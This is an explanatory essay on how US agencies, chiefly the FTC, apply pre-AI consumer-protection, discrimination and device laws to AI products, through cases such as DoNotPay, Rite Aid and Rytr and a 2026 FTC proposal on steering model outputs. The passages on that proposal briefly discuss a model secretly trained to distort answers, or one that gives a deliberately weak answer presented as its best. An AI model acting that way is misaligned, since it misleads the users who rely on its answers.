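# How regulators have applied laws written before AI to AI systems

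## How can a law written before AI apply to an AI system?

American regulators have dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) mostly under statutes that Congress passed before AI products were common. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, relies on a 1914 act. Congress banned job discrimination in 1964 and credit discrimination in 1974. A 1940 act governs investment advisers, and a 1938 act covers makers of medical devices, with premarket review added in 1976. Congress has not passed a general AI statute. In mid-September 2026, some House Democrats were still asking the Speaker to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

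Statutes written before AI can apply to AI systems because few of them name a technology. Congress usually wrote them to cover a kind of business, conduct, product or harm. A lender that unlawfully refuses a customer breaks the law whether the decision came from a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network.

### Four triggers

Some laws apply only to certain kinds of organizations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers creditors, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employers, unions and employment agencies, and the Investment Advisers Act covers firms that give paid advice about securities. A company outside a law's category has no duties under that law, whatever its software can do. An agency's authority can have similar limits. In a memo on its enforcement authority, the FTC (2025) lists banks, federal credit unions and common carriers among the businesses outside its general power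 to investigate.

A company can also come under a statute because of what it says. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A false claim about a chatbot violates this ban just as a false claim about a diet pill does.

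Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, the purpose for which its maker offers it. If two companies sold identical programs, one as a diary for joggers and the other as a detector of heart disease, only the second company would clearly be selling a medical device.

Other laws depend on a practice's effects. Unfairness, the other half of the Section 5 ban, covers practices that cause substantial injury which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which the benefits do not outweigh. Discrimination law covers both intentional discrimination on a protected ground such as race, sex or age (disparate treatment) and neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent (disparate impact). An employer who instructs a ranking model to mark down women commits disparate treatment. One who instructs it to favor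 unbroken work histories, and so passes over more women without a good business reason, risks liability for disparate impact. Much of the worry about biased AI concerns disparate impact, because a model can learn a stand-in for race or sex from its training data without anyone intending it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281).

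Many statutes need more than one trigger. Title VII, for instance, requires both an employer and discrimination.

### One model, four uses

Suppose a developer licenses one language model, unchanged, to four customers.

Suppose a finance company uses an AI model to decide loan applications, and the model rejects one. The company is a creditor, so it may not discriminate, and it must give the applicant an adverse action notice stating the specific reasons for the rejection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can enforce both duties. Because the company is not a bank, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can too.

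If a retailer uses an AI model to rank job applicants, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can investigate because the retailer is an employer and the ranking affects who gets hired. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has no role in this case.

If a software firm sells an AI model to hospitals as a tool that suggests diagnoses from patients' scans, that medical purpose makes the model a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require the firm to show that it is safe and effective. The same model would not be a medical device if it were used to answer a student's questions about anatomy.

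An investment adviser owes its clients duties of care and loyalty however it arrives at a recommendation. If an advisory firm lets an AI model recommend a share to a client, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can therefore examine whether the advice served the client's interest.

So five agencies have power over at least one of the four uses, but none has power over the model itself. None can require the developer to get a license for the model, or to test it before release, merely because of its capabilities. A regulator can sometimes act against the model as a remedy once someone has broken the law. The FTC, for example, has made firms destroy algorithms that they trained on data they should not have collected. Export-control law, which applies to an item and its destination, comes closer to regulating the model itself.

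The example also distinguishes the developer, which builds an AI model, from the deployer, which uses it on customers, workers or patients. Most of the duties above fall on deployers. The developer is responsible mainly for its own conduct, such as making false claims about the model or offering it for diagnosis itself. The older federal statutes do not contain this pair of terms, but Colorado's legislature wrote both into a 2024 AI act. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten*, a law firm's alert to employers, explained that the act would require deployers to take reasonable care with high-risk systems and assess their impact every year. The state has since repealed and replaced the act, as Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

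### The joint statement of April 2023

On April 25, 2023, the heads of the CFPB, the EEOC, the FTC and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems" just as they apply to other practices. They defined "automated systems" broadly enough to include ordinary software that helps people complete tasks or make decisions.

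Each agency cited steps it had already taken. The CFPB had told lenders that they cannot excuse a violation of credit law by saying their technology is too complex, opaque or new. The EEOC had explained how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software. The Justice Department had argued in a private lawsuit that the Fair Housing Act covers algorithmic tenant screening, and the FTC had issued orders to destroy algorithms. The officials also warned that developers do not always understand the settings in which others will use their systems, and that the workings of a "black box" system can be unclear even to its developer.

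Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, put the point most bluntly in the FTC press release: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *Four federal agencies reaffirm authority to monitor automated systems for unlawful discrimination* that the statement "does not break any new ground". That seems right, and the core of the statement was hard to dispute because the four officials claimed no new power.

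Regulators have sometimes applied a statute as it plainly reads and sometimes relied on a new reading of it. A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine a human employee in place of the model. If a lender would have to give an applicant reasons for a loan officer's decision, it must also give reasons for a model's decision, and the CFPB needs no theory about AI to say so. The tenant-screening case is less simple because a screening company is not a landlord. The Justice Department had to argue that a housing statute covers a company that only scores applicants.

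The FTC proposed a more novel application of the long-standing ban on deception in a policy statement on July 1, 2026, which President Trump had ordered in Executive Order 14365. Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who once advised Khan, interprets the statement to mean that AI companies implicitly promise answers free of ideological bias, so a company that secretly builds in such a bias may be deceiving its users. This application depends on a contestable claim about what people expect from a chatbot.

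Agencies take more legal risk than they did in 2023 when they interpret an old statute in a new way. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may not defer to an agency's interpretation just because the text is unclear.

### What regulators can do with their powers

An agency with power over a use still has to choose an instrument. The table ranks eight of them roughly from weakest to strongest.

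| Instrument | Whom it binds | Precedent for later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Nobody | None |
| Guidance | Nobody outside the agency | None |
| Compulsory study | The recipient, who must answer | None |
| Civil investigative demand | The recipient, who must produce what the agency seeks | None |
| Consent order | The company that signs | None in court, though other companies read it as a signal |
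| Litigated judgment | The losing party | Yes, above all from an appeals court |
| Binding rule | Everyone it covers | The rule is itself law until the agency repeals it or a court strikes it down |
| Premarket approval | The maker, before it can sell | None in court |

Guidance is an agency's published reading of a law, and the agency can withdraw it quickly. The joint statement included a note that it "is not enforceable". In early 2025, after Andrea Lucas became acting chair, the EEOC took down the disability document that the statement had cited, along with a 2023 document on AI and Title VII. The statutes still applied, as Cooley reminded employers, but employers lost the agency's account of how to comply and perhaps some of their reason to expect enforcement.

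The FTC can compel information in two ways. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer written questions about their business even when it has no enforcement case in mind, and it can publish parts of what it learns. A company that misses the deadline faces a daily penalty after a thirty-day grace period. Before any lawsuit, the FTC can also issue a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena and requires the recipient to provide documents or testimony. The recipient can petition the full Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. These investigations are generally non-public, so outsiders often learn of one only because the target has disclosed it.

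Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding duties, usually without admitting wrongdoing and without a court ruling on the legal theory. At the FTC, the company also gives up its right to judicial review. The public has thirty days to comment before the Commission decides whether to make the order final, and each later violation of a final order can bring a civil penalty. Settling is attractive to an agency with an untested theory because it avoids the risk that a judge will reject the theory, but it also leaves the theory without a judge's endorsement.

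Litigation is slower and riskier than a settlement, but unlike a settlement, it can expose companies outside the case to penalties. Once the Commission has found a practice unfair or deceptive in a litigated administrative case and issued a final order, it can seek penalties from other companies that engage in the practice knowing it is unlawful. It usually proves that knowledge by showing that it sent them a copy or summary of its decision. The FTC can also go straight to a federal court for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so it does not always have to wait for harm.

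A rule applies to a whole industry at once. To write a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice, the FTC must first have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent" and then offer informal hearings with limited rights of cross-examination. This process suits an established, common abuse better than a danger that one or two companies have just created.

Regulators usually act after a product is on sale, but premarket approval requires the maker to satisfy the regulator first. The FDA has this power over the riskiest medical devices, but the FTC has no similar power over consumer products, including AI. Its nearest equivalent is for mergers, where companies planning a large one must notify the government and wait before closing the deal.

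### Federal AI policy, 2023 to 2026

An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot amend a statute, so most of the steps below changed how agencies used the laws without changing the laws themselves.

- October 2023. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed agencies to use their regulatory and enforcement tools on AI safety, privacy and discrimination.
- January 2025. President Trump rescinded that order on inauguration day. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, under which agencies had to review what they had done under Biden's order and suspend whatever conflicted with a policy of American "AI dominance".
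- July 2025. Senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a bill. Later that month the White House published an AI Action Plan, with 103 recommendations by the count in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).
- December 2025. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. The Justice Department set up a task force to challenge such laws in January 2026, and in March the administration asked Congress for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.
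- June 2026. Trump called on developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. The order is voluntary and disclaims any licensing regime, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Two days later a bipartisan House proposal would have preempted state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The same month, the administration used a temporary export control to limit foreigners' access to an Anthropic model.
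- September 29, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It provides for outside evaluators and board oversight, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies also undertook to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The same day Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change with no effect on older statutes that use neither.

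## When does the FTC treat an AI product as deceptive or unfair?

Section 5 lets the FTC act against an AI product that is either deceptive or unfair. Most of its AI cases rest on deception, probably because deception is easier to prove, since investigators can compare an advertisement with the facts. A product can be unfair because of what it does to people, even if its seller has told no lies. The FTC has alleged unfairness much less often in AI cases, and it later withdrew the charge against Rytr, a maker of writing software.

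### The test for deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to a congressional committee. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use a product.

The FTC can find a claim deceptive without showing that any customer believed it. It looks at the overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. A seller is not responsible for a few buyers' unreasonable interpretations, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also generally ignores boasts that ordinary people do not take seriously. But it did not excuse a company that called a television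 antenna an "electronic miracle", because the company's other exaggerated claims gave buyers reason to believe the phrase.

When a company aims a product at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the advertising. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material, so materiality is not in serious doubt in most AI advertising cases.

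Under the FTC's substantiation doctrine, a company that makes an objective claim about its product also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. The FTC can therefore win without proving that an AI model performs badly, by showing that the company advertised a level of performance without adequate evidence.

### Cases about what companies claimed

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three targeted sellers of money-making schemes, who had told customers that AI-powered online shops would earn them large incomes. The other two targeted Rytr and DoNotPay, a subscription service that offered legal help from a chatbot. The table compares the DoNotPay case with five later ones that also concerned a company's claims.

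| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (September 2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could do the work of a human lawyer | The company never tested whether the output matched a lawyer's, and retained no lawyers | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers, and no more such claims without evidence |
| Evolv (November 2024) | Its AI scanners could tell weapons from harmless belongings | The scanners missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student, and flagged harmless items | Certain schools could cancel their contracts; no more unsupported claims |
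| IntelliVision (December 2024) | Its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias and had learned from millions of faces | The training images showed only about 100,000 people, and the company lacked evidence of zero bias | No more claims about accuracy or bias without reliable tests |
| Workado (April 2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98 percent accurate | On general-purpose text it was right 53 percent of the time | The company must hold evidence for its claims and notify customers |
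| Air AI (August 2025) | Its conversational AI could replace staff, and buyers could make substantial money from it | The earnings and refund promises were false, and some buyers lost as much as $250,000 | The FTC sued in federal court |
| Cox Media Group and two marketing firms (May 2026) | Their AI listened to conversations through smart devices, with people's consent | The service did not listen to anyone, and people had not consented | About $930,000 in total; final orders in August 2026 |

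The DoNotPay case is the clearest use of the substantiation doctrine. The FTC only had to show that the company had no grounds for comparing its chatbot to a lawyer, not that the chatbot gave bad legal advice. Workado had some grounds for a narrower claim than the one it made. Its developers had trained the model on academic writing, but the company advertised the detector for marketing copy and other ordinary text, where it did little better than chance.

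The IntelliVision case was harder because people disagree about what makes a face-recognition system unbiased. The word could mean that error rates are equal for every group, or only that the designers favored nobody. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner in the minority, voted for the settlement but declined to endorse a single definition. He thought a company that uses an ambiguous word in its advertising must be able to support each reasonable meaning, as the 1983 rule on claims with two readings requires.

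The Cox Media Group case shows most clearly that a deception charge can depend very little on AI. The companies sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening", which they said could target advertisements using people's real-time conversations. According to a law firm's newsletter, *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (September 15, 2026)*, the FTC alleged that the companies instead used email lists resold by data brokers, which included data gathered without consent. The FTC could base its deception charge solely on the difference between what the companies advertised and what they sold. A service that really eavesdropped on people without their consent would have done much more harm and raised questions under wiretap law.

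These cases therefore regulate AI mainly through its advertising. Workado may keep selling a detector that is right 53 percent of the time as long as it does not present the detector as more accurate. If a company promises little about its model, the FTC has few claims to check against the facts. The law on omissions partly addresses this problem. In its 1983 letter, the FTC also took the position that anyone who sells a product implies that it is fit for its purpose. But it added that an omission is not deceptive merely because consumers would have benefited from the information.

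Deception cases have had support in both parties. The FTC brought half of the cases in the table under Lina Khan and half after President Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025.

### The test for unfairness

The unfairness test is stricter because the FTC once used its unfairness power so broadly that Congress nearly took it away. In the 1970s the agency proposed sweeping rules for whole industries. Congress let its funding lapse for several days, barred it from basing new rules that restrict advertising on unfairness, and did not reauthorize it for fourteen years, as the FTC (2003) recounts. The agency responded in 1980 with its *Commission Statement of Policy on the Scope of the Consumer Unfairness Jurisdiction*, which based the power on injury to consumers. Congress wrote a similar test into the statute in 1994.

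The unfairness test, in section 45(n) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, has three elements: the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Because likely injury counts, the FTC can act before anyone is harmed, though it needs more than speculation. The statute also allows the FTC to treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for a finding. The agency therefore cannot condemn an AI system just because it offends a public policy such as racial equality, and must also identify an injury.

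Under the 1980 statement, substantial injury usually involves financial loss or risks to health or safety, and emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. That could make unfairness harder for the FTC to establish in AI cases, where the complaint is often that a system humiliated or upset someone.

### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops between about 2012 and 2020. Employees built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people whom the company suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing, often using blurry security footage or phone pictures. Cameras captured the faces of people who came in, and software compared each face with the watchlist and gave each comparison a confidence score. When a score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, the software sent an alert to employees' phones. The alert generally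 left out the score but included an instruction, most often to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

The FTC (2023) filed its complaint in December 2023 together with a proposed settlement. It had substantial evidence of injury. Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they logged no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts. In one five-day period, the software reported a single person more than 900 times, in over 130 shops across the country. Employees who acted on false matches followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of relatives, and turned them away before they could buy medicine. They searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so distraught. The FTC did not have to rely on emotional harm alone, because these incidents involved searches, lost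 access to medicine and a risk of wrongful arrest.

The FTC traced these injuries to precautions Rite Aid had not taken. The company did not ask its first vendor for accuracy tests, although the vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. It did not measure false matches during its pilot, and it let employees break its own rules on image quality. An employee presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

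Customers could not have avoided injury from the watchlist, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it.

The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid is least detailed on the system's benefits. The FTC asserted in one sentence that the benefits did not outweigh the harms, and it did not estimate how much theft the system had prevented. A judge might have wanted more, but Rite Aid settled, so no judge had to rule on the question.

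The Rite Aid case was the FTC's first unfairness case over allegedly discriminatory AI. Section 5 does not mention race or sex, and the FTC does not enforce a general civil-rights law against shops, so it had to count unequal treatment as part of the consumer injury. About 80 percent of Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. In one incident, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the error.

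The statistical evidence of unequal accuracy was indirect. Rite Aid had never checked whether its error rates differed by race or sex, and the FTC did not report such rates either. The FTC used the confidence scores instead, since low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. Low scores were significantly more likely for alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and for alerts about people with typically feminine names.

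The FTC accused Rite Aid of using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to address the risk of false matches. The charge did not depend on proving discrimination, because a false accusation injures a customer of any race. That made the FTC's theory safer than a claim that Section 5 itself bans disparate impact, but it still lacked a court's endorsement. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) cites the Republican commissioner's earlier criticism, from a case against a car dealer, that the FTC had asserted authority over "unfair discrimination" only in settlements.

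According to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, Rite Aid replied that the case concerned a pilot program in a limited number of shops, which it had ended more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. The timing mattered because the FTC was suing for an injunction, which is not available for conduct that is simply over. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had stopped only when it learned press coverage was about to appear, and that it still had the means and incentive to start again.

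The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and requires it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If it later uses any automated system that identifies people by their bodies or behavior, it must first test the system for accuracy, notify people it adds to a watchlist, and shut the system down if it cannot control the risks, according to the FTC. The law firm Perkins Coie read the case as a sign that the FTC would use its authority over unfair practices to require reasonable safeguards on automated tools generally. That seems a fair reading of the FTC's intentions in 2023, when its three sitting commissioners, all Democrats, voted for the case.

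### Rytr and liability for making a tool

Rite Aid used its system itself, and its own employees confronted the customers, while Rytr made a tool for others to use and was at least one step further from any injury. Rytr sold subscriptions to a writing assistant with 43 templates for emails, blog posts, story plots and other text. One template generated testimonials and reviews after the user chose a tone and typed a few words. Given "this product" and "dog shampoo", the software produced a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet now shed less and had a shinier coat.

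In September 2024 the FTC brought a complaint against Rytr LLC, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*. It alleged that the company had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, and that offering a template for generating reviews was itself unfair. The FTC's three Democrats voted for the complaint, and its two Republicans dissented. Rytr settled and agreed not to sell any service for generating reviews. The order became final that December.

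The majority argued that because the software made up facts the user had not supplied, its reviews would almost certainly be false if the user posted them. It concluded that the template had little or no legitimate use. Rytr's usage records also showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches, and another produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services. The majority argued that readers could not tell such reviews from real ones and that honest competitors would lose sales.

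Two consumer groups backed the settlement. Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed that users did not have to enter anything about their own experience with a product. Consumer Reports (2024) called the injury to consumers substantial and foreseeable.

Precedent supported the dissenters. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traced toolmaker liability to a 1922 Supreme Court case against a clothing company that put false wool labels on its goods. The shops that bought the clothes knew the truth, but their customers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible. Later cases extended liability to companies that wrote misleading sales material for others to repeat, and to makers of punch boards, lottery cards with no real use except in illegal promotions. Ferguson said that Rytr had made no false statement and that its template could help an honest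 customer draft an honest review. If a possible unlawful use were enough for liability, he argued, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be liable too. He compared the template to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court declined to treat as a copyright violation because it had substantial lawful uses.

Holyoak disputed the unfairness charge. She considered the injury speculative because the FTC had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. She also thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. For example, a draft that mentions shedding might remind a dog owner reviewing a shampoo that it had in fact made the shedding worse, and the owner could then correct the draft and publish a more useful review.

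Some lawyers outside the agency also found the complaint odd. In *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, McDowell and Gorecki noted that the FTC usually pairs a "means and instrumentalities" charge with an allegation of an underlying deception. They would have expected this complaint to allege something about what Rytr's users did with the reviews.

Much of the disagreement was about facts, and the two sides were closer on the law than their language suggests. Ferguson accepted that a toolmaker can be liable if its product has no reasonable use except deception, and said he might have supported the case if that were true of Rytr. He also accepted liability for a toolmaker that knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive.

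On those facts, neither side is fully convincing. The pencil comparison is weak because a pencil does not generate false content. It is hard to think of an honest reason to generate 83,000 reviews of moving services, and Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts would probably have been fake if anyone had used them. But the majority did not allege that Rytr knew what these subscribers were doing, or that any false review had reached a consumer. The majority condemned the template itself, while a narrower complaint focused on the heaviest users and what Rytr knew about them might have met Ferguson's standard.

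On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). The White House's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. This was the first time it did so, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The statute lets the Commission reopen an order when the public interest requires it, and Rytr consented. Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner listed on the document, largely adopted the 2024 dissents. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they concluded that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5, so the order protected nobody and could only hinder innovation. They cited the DoNotPay order as an example of enforcement they would continue.

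The immediate effect on consumers was probably small, since Rytr had withdrawn the template before the complaint came out. A separate FTC rule from August 2024 also bans businesses from buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, as MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* noted. A business that buys fake reviews can still be liable even if the toolmaker is not.

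The reversal matters more for developers of general-purpose models. Almost any such model can write a fake review but also has lawful uses. Under the Commission's 2025 reasoning, the model's developer would be liable for a user's deception only in narrow circumstances, chiefly if it supplied deceptive material itself or had reason to know what the user intended. No court has ruled on either position, so a later Commission could bring a similar case.

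### The study of companion chatbots

A companion chatbot imitates a friend, partner or confidant. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FTC referred to the Justice Department a complaint that Snap's My AI chatbot had put young users at risk. Ferguson objected to the referral. Under his chairmanship, the agency began by gathering information instead. On September 11, 2025, it used its Section 6(b) power to compel information about companion chatbots from seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

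The FTC asked how the companies test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, before and after release. It also asked how they make money from engagement, how they design and approve characters, what they tell users and parents about the risks, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with the contents of conversations. Many of the answers would matter in a later case. A claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers could be deceptive, and the FTC would judge the claim from a teenager's standpoint if the company had aimed it at teenagers. The FTC would need to know for an unfairness case what the company's own tests had shown, as it did with Rite Aid, and whether a child or parent could reasonably have avoided the harm.

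It is unclear what the study has led to. Meador wrote at the time that the Commission should not hesitate to act if later, more targeted inquiries showed a violation. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020, and its staff published their report in September 2024.

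## Can the FTC call the steering of a model's answers deceptive?

In its AI advertising cases, the FTC compared what a company claimed with what it sold. On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed to apply the ban on deception to how developers shape a model's answers. Under its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a developer that secretly trains a model to put another aim ahead of accuracy may be deceiving its users, even if it does so to comply with a state law.

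The commissioners voted 2-0 to publish the proposal, and the public had until July 31 to comment. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. There appears to be no final version and no case that relies on the proposal. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* called it "curious" that the FTC asked for comments, since a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

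### The order behind the proposal

In Executive Order 14365, President Trump gave the FTC's chairman 90 days to explain when the FTC Act preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The order assumed that the act preempts some of them. The FTC missed the deadline by more than three months.

Trump's order named Colorado's AI act as a law that could "force AI models to produce false results", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). His Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 used similar language and barred federal agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". The government has wide freedom to decide what it buys, but the FTC's proposal would extend the same concern to models that companies sell to everyone else.

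### The FTC's argument

The argument has five steps.

1. AI companies represent, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to produce the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Users rely on this. They have no reason to expect answers "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives".
3. A company that steers a model away from the aims its users set, or would reasonably expect, is therefore likely to mislead them. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices".
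4. An attempt to comply with a state law does not excuse the deception.
5. A company may avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing that its model has other priorities.

The disclosure has to be hard to miss. The law firm Spencer Fane explains that a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and that the disclosure must be more prominent the further a practice departs from what users expect.

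The FTC does not regard hallucinations, the false answers that come from a model's technical limitations, as violations in themselves, but a company that understates how often they happen may be deceiving people. According to Spencer Fane, the agency is also not concerned about blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. The FTC took no position on whether steering could also be unfair.

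Much of this is conventional. A developer that advertised straight answers and then secretly rigged them would have little defense, and Sayyed (2026), in partly favorable comments, regards several of the proposal's principles as settled law. What is new is that the FTC infers much of the developer's promise from what users expect of an AI product, then judges the developer's training choices against that promise.

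### Colorado's law

The original Colorado act gave AI companies broad duties to avoid outputs that could produce a disparate impact, even when the impact came from a customer's foreseeable use of the model. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, but the FTC believes the new version has a similar flaw because a developer might still be liable for discrimination that its customers cause. The agency predicts that a developer would "suppress accuracy and interpose other objectives, such as so-called 'equity'" to avoid liability, and then hide the change.

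Suppose a developer finds that its hiring model ranks women lower than men, and adjusts the model to avoid liability in Colorado. An employer bought the model to find the best candidates. On the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived the employer if the adjustment made the rankings worse and the developer kept quiet about it. But the FTC has not pointed to anything in Colorado's law that requires worse rankings or silence. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center that shares the FTC's dislike of a patchwork of state AI rules, makes this criticism in its comments, arguing that the FTC has only speculated about how a company might respond to the law.

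### What counts as an accurate answer

The adjusted hiring model also might not be less accurate. If the developer trained it on the decisions of managers who favored men, removing that preference makes the model worse at predicting what those managers would have decided, but may well make it better at predicting who will do the job well. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia argue that correcting a bias can improve accuracy. They mention genetic risk scores that work less well for non-white patients because the training data lacked racial variety.

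The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) distinguish between kinds of AI. Researchers can check a model that reads medical scans against confirmed diagnoses, but they have no such set of correct answers for a model that evaluates job applications. A chatbot's individual factual statements can be true or false, but the groups think calling the chatbot as a whole "accurate" makes no more sense than calling a search engine's algorithm accurate.

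They also argue that there is no unaltered model for a developer to return to. A developer first trains a language model to predict text. This gives the model a grasp of language but leaves it poor at many useful tasks. In post-training, the developer trains it to answer questions and hold a conversation, often using people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and those judgments reflect values. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise argues that the FTC has misunderstood how companies build AI systems. The FTC itself accepts that a model serves several objectives at once, including clarity and relevance.

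The critics' objection goes a little too far, because the FTC does not need a perfectly neutral model for comparison to prove a lie. If a developer's emails showed that it had trained a chatbot to give a false figure for a city's murder rate, a judge could compare the answer with police records. The objection is much stronger on disputed questions, where people disagree about which answers are distorted.

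### Safety training and refusals

*US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that, under the proposal, companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses may violate Section 5. Developers routinely train chatbots this way. As the Massachusetts Attorney General points out, they also train models to refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction or to produce sexual images of children. The FTC's exception for illegal content covers the sexual images and probably much of the weapons help. It is less clear how the proposal would treat a chatbot that withholds dangerous but lawful information, such as the lethal dose of a common drug.

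A plain refusal is hard to call deceptive, because the user can see that the model has not answered. The FTC would have a stronger case against a developer whose model gave a deliberately weak answer and presented it as its best. Under the FTC's reasoning, a good motive would not be a defense, so the case would depend on whether users expected the model to weaken its answers.

Federal law sometimes requires developers or their customers to change outputs too. In February 2026 the Justice Department settled with a company whose AI-generated job advertisements excluded US workers. The department would presumably approve if a developer retrained its model to stop writing such advertisements.

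The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), bases its reply on this kind of case. It argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including civil-rights law, so a developer that removes unlawful bias is doing what its users expect. EPIC cites a July 2026 poll by a civil-rights coalition in which 75 percent of respondents supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll shows what people want the law to require, not what they believe about the chatbots they already use. The FTC's evidence is also thin. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the agency cited no surveys, studies of consumer understanding or complaint data to support its view of what users expect.

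### What AI companies promise

ICLE reviewed the published terms and policies of six AI services. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Anthropic warns that outputs may contain "material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate". Google, DeepSeek, Gab AI and xAI, which makes Grok, give similar warnings. ICLE concludes that reasonable users would not expect perfect accuracy or complete neutrality. It adds that a court might treat xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" as a boast rather than a factual claim.

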